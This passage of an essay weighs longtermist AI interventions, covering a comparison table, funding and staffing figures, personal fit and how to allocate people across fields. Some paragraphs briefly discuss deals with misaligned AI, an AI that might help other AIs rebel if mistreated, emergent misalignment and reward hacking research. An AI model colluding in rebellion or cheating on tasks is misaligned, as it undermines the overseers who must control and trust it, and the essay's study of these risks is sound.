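| Family | Can it wait for aligned AI? | Would its effects last? | Risk of backfiring | Neglectedness | Strength of evidence |
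|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading power | *No* | *Yes, if it prevents a permanent regime* | *High* | Tens of people | *Good on the danger, weak on remedies*: past coups, early audits |
| Improving judgement | *Partly* | *Tools no, trust perhaps* | *Medium* | *Medium* | *Good for short-term effects*: large experiments |
| Cooperation and bargaining | *Partly* | *Yes, if early conventions stick* | *Medium* | *High* | *Moderate*: theory, tests on AI models |
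| Planning for an emergency or slowdown | *No* | *Only through the disasters it averts* | *Medium* | *Medium* | *Fairly good*: real incidents in 2026 |
| Backup plans for misaligned AI | *No* | *Unclear* | *Medium to high* | *High* | *Weak*: a few small experiments |
| Widening moral concern | *Partly* | *Unclear* | *High* | A handful of people on digital minds | *Weak to moderate*: surveys, tests on AI models |
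| Rules for space | *Mostly* | *Yes, if they set precedents* | *Medium* | *High* | *Weak*: cost estimates, legal history |
| Choosing an AI's character | *No* | *Partly, if it survives later training* | *Medium* | *Medium* | *Moderate*: tests on current models |
| Making AI averse to risk | *No* | *Unclear, since later training may erase it* | *Medium* | *High* | *Moderate*: about 70% success on the largest gambles |

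Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because for a longtermist an intervention whose effects disappear is worth very little, however strong its evidence is. Someone who cares mainly about the next twenty years can ignore much of the column on how long effects last, which moves emergency planning up and rules for space down. A longtermist who thinks a lock-in is only a few years away might also rank emergency planning highly, because its effects would only have to last until then.

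The columns are also connected. Evidence is often weak because a field is neglected, so a low evidence score can be a reason to fund a study as well as a reason for doubt. A high risk of backfiring is harder to excuse, because adding people to a badly designed project makes it worse.

### Interventions that get in each other's way

Protecting digital minds can conflict with keeping control of AI. 80,000 Hours thinks that people will treat AI systems as tools or slaves by default, but that AI systems with rights could soon dominate the world through their numbers. Nguyen accepts that making AI wiser by training it on difficult philosophical questions could also make it harder to control.

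Publicity is a less obvious source of conflict. Dickens argues that warnings about superintelligence have led some people to start AI companies and others to call for a race with China, because they concluded that AI was dangerous only in someone else's hands. Warnings about coups or a land grab in space could easily have the same effect, since they also show what someone could gain by controlling AI. Dickens wants campaigners to emphasise misalignment, which is dangerous whoever builds the AI. That is good advice for a campaign against extinction, but people campaigning against AI-enabled dictatorship have to say that power over AI is valuable. They can pair the warning with a proposal to share that power.

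MacAskill's suggestions for preventing autocracy include export controls to slow autocracies down and credible promises to share the benefits of AI. The controls might gain time, but they also give China a reason to doubt the promises. Dickens would prefer an international treaty, which China would have to sign.

Other interventions support each other. An AI with moderate aims might want only to have its weights restored one day, or to have a little computing power to run train simulations (Nguyen's example), and people could easily grant either wish. But if developers have treated earlier models badly, the AI may expect to gain nothing by being honest and may help other AIs rebel. Treating AIs well therefore makes deals with misaligned AI more credible, and it would be right anyway if the AI has interests that matter.

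Work on s-risks has also helped alignment, so counting only its effect on spite undervalues it. The Center on Long-Term Risk took part in the original research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious more generally. It then led work on "inoculation prompting", in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it as part of its character. Anthropic found that the technique prevented reward hacking (scoring well by cheating on a task) from leading to misalignment.

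### Money and staff

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists giving by the main funders of AI safety, using best guesses where they publish no figures.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
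| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

With the smaller funders included, the total rises from about $570 million to about $1.85 billion. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and Coefficient's figure for 2026 seems to cover other catastrophic risks too, so the true increase may be smaller.

Manifund does not separate alignment from other work. Macroscopic comes closest to specialising in the subjects discussed here, since its AI priorities are preventing misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Longview has a private fund for digital minds but publishes no total for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, which is 0.04% of what Coefficient expects to give. *Transparency* (2026) lists Coefficient and Macroscopic among the center's funders.

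Such a small request suggests that money is not the only obstacle. The Center's executive director stepped down in January 2025, its research director left in August, and departures forced it to cut back its community-building work. Even with a large grant, the Center couldn't immediately replace people who have spent years on an unusual subject.

The available head counts are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of 600 full-time technical staff and 500 non-technical staff, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. 80,000 Hours puts alignment and control research at around 1,000 people. Its career guide says that tens of people work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power, but its list of problems says "only a handful".

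If alignment and control have 1,000 people and power concentration has 50, one more person expands the first field by 0.1% and the second by 2%. If each doubling of staff also solves a constant share of a problem, ranking the two equally implies that power concentration scores only a twentieth as high on importance times tractability, or a hundredth as high if it has ten people. 80,000 Hours gives no such figure, and may not have reached its ranking by multiplying. But by this calculation, anyone who thinks the two problems are about equally important and tractable would rank power concentration far ahead.

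### Personal fit

80,000 Hours estimates that a person may have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that suits them better. It considers its top three problems nearly tied, so personal fit should usually decide between them. Fit can also outweigh a real difference in importance between problems. Suppose an average person does three times as much good working on AI audits as on space law, but a former treaty negotiator's advantage over the average person is ten times larger in space law than in audits. She would do more than three times as much good working on space law, even though it ranks lower.

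Forethought ranks a coalition of machine-learning researchers last on its list of eight, but thinks it would suit a former researcher in the field, perhaps working with an experienced campaigner. Someone with that background might reasonably start with the coalition. For political advocacy, Dickens cites a 2009 book on lobbying, which found that most factors did not predict success, but that the number of former government policymakers a campaign employed was one of the best predictors.

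Fit matters even more where a clumsy attempt could do harm. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* advises most people to bear the problem in mind for now without working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. It says that working on it directly is probably the best option for people who are well placed to help. A problem can therefore rank near the top and still be the wrong choice for most readers.

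### Why not send everyone to the top item?

A ranking of where one more person would do the most good is a poor guide to where the next hundred should go. Suppose two fields have ten people each, and each doubling of staff does 2 units of good in the first field and 1 in the second. If 100 newcomers all join the first field, it grows to 110 people, about 3.5 doublings, which does 6.9 units of good. If 70 join the first field and 30 join the second, the first doubles three times and the second twice, which does 6 + 2 = 8 units. The first field should get most of the newcomers, but once ten have joined it, the next person would do just as much good in the second.

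Exploring a neglected problem also produces information that others can use. If one person spends a year on digital minds and finds something useful to do, fifty people can follow. If she finds nothing, they can work on something else, and the search has taken one year of work instead of fifty. This favours sending a few people to several uncertain fields early on, then concentrating on one later if it turns out well.

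These arguments are stronger for a large funder than for one person, who usually can't split a career nine ways without being mediocre at all of it. 80,000 Hours suggests imagining how the world's effort would ideally be divided, then choosing a problem that gets far less than its share and that one is well placed to work on. The answer changes as others act on it, and 80,000 Hours says its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice.
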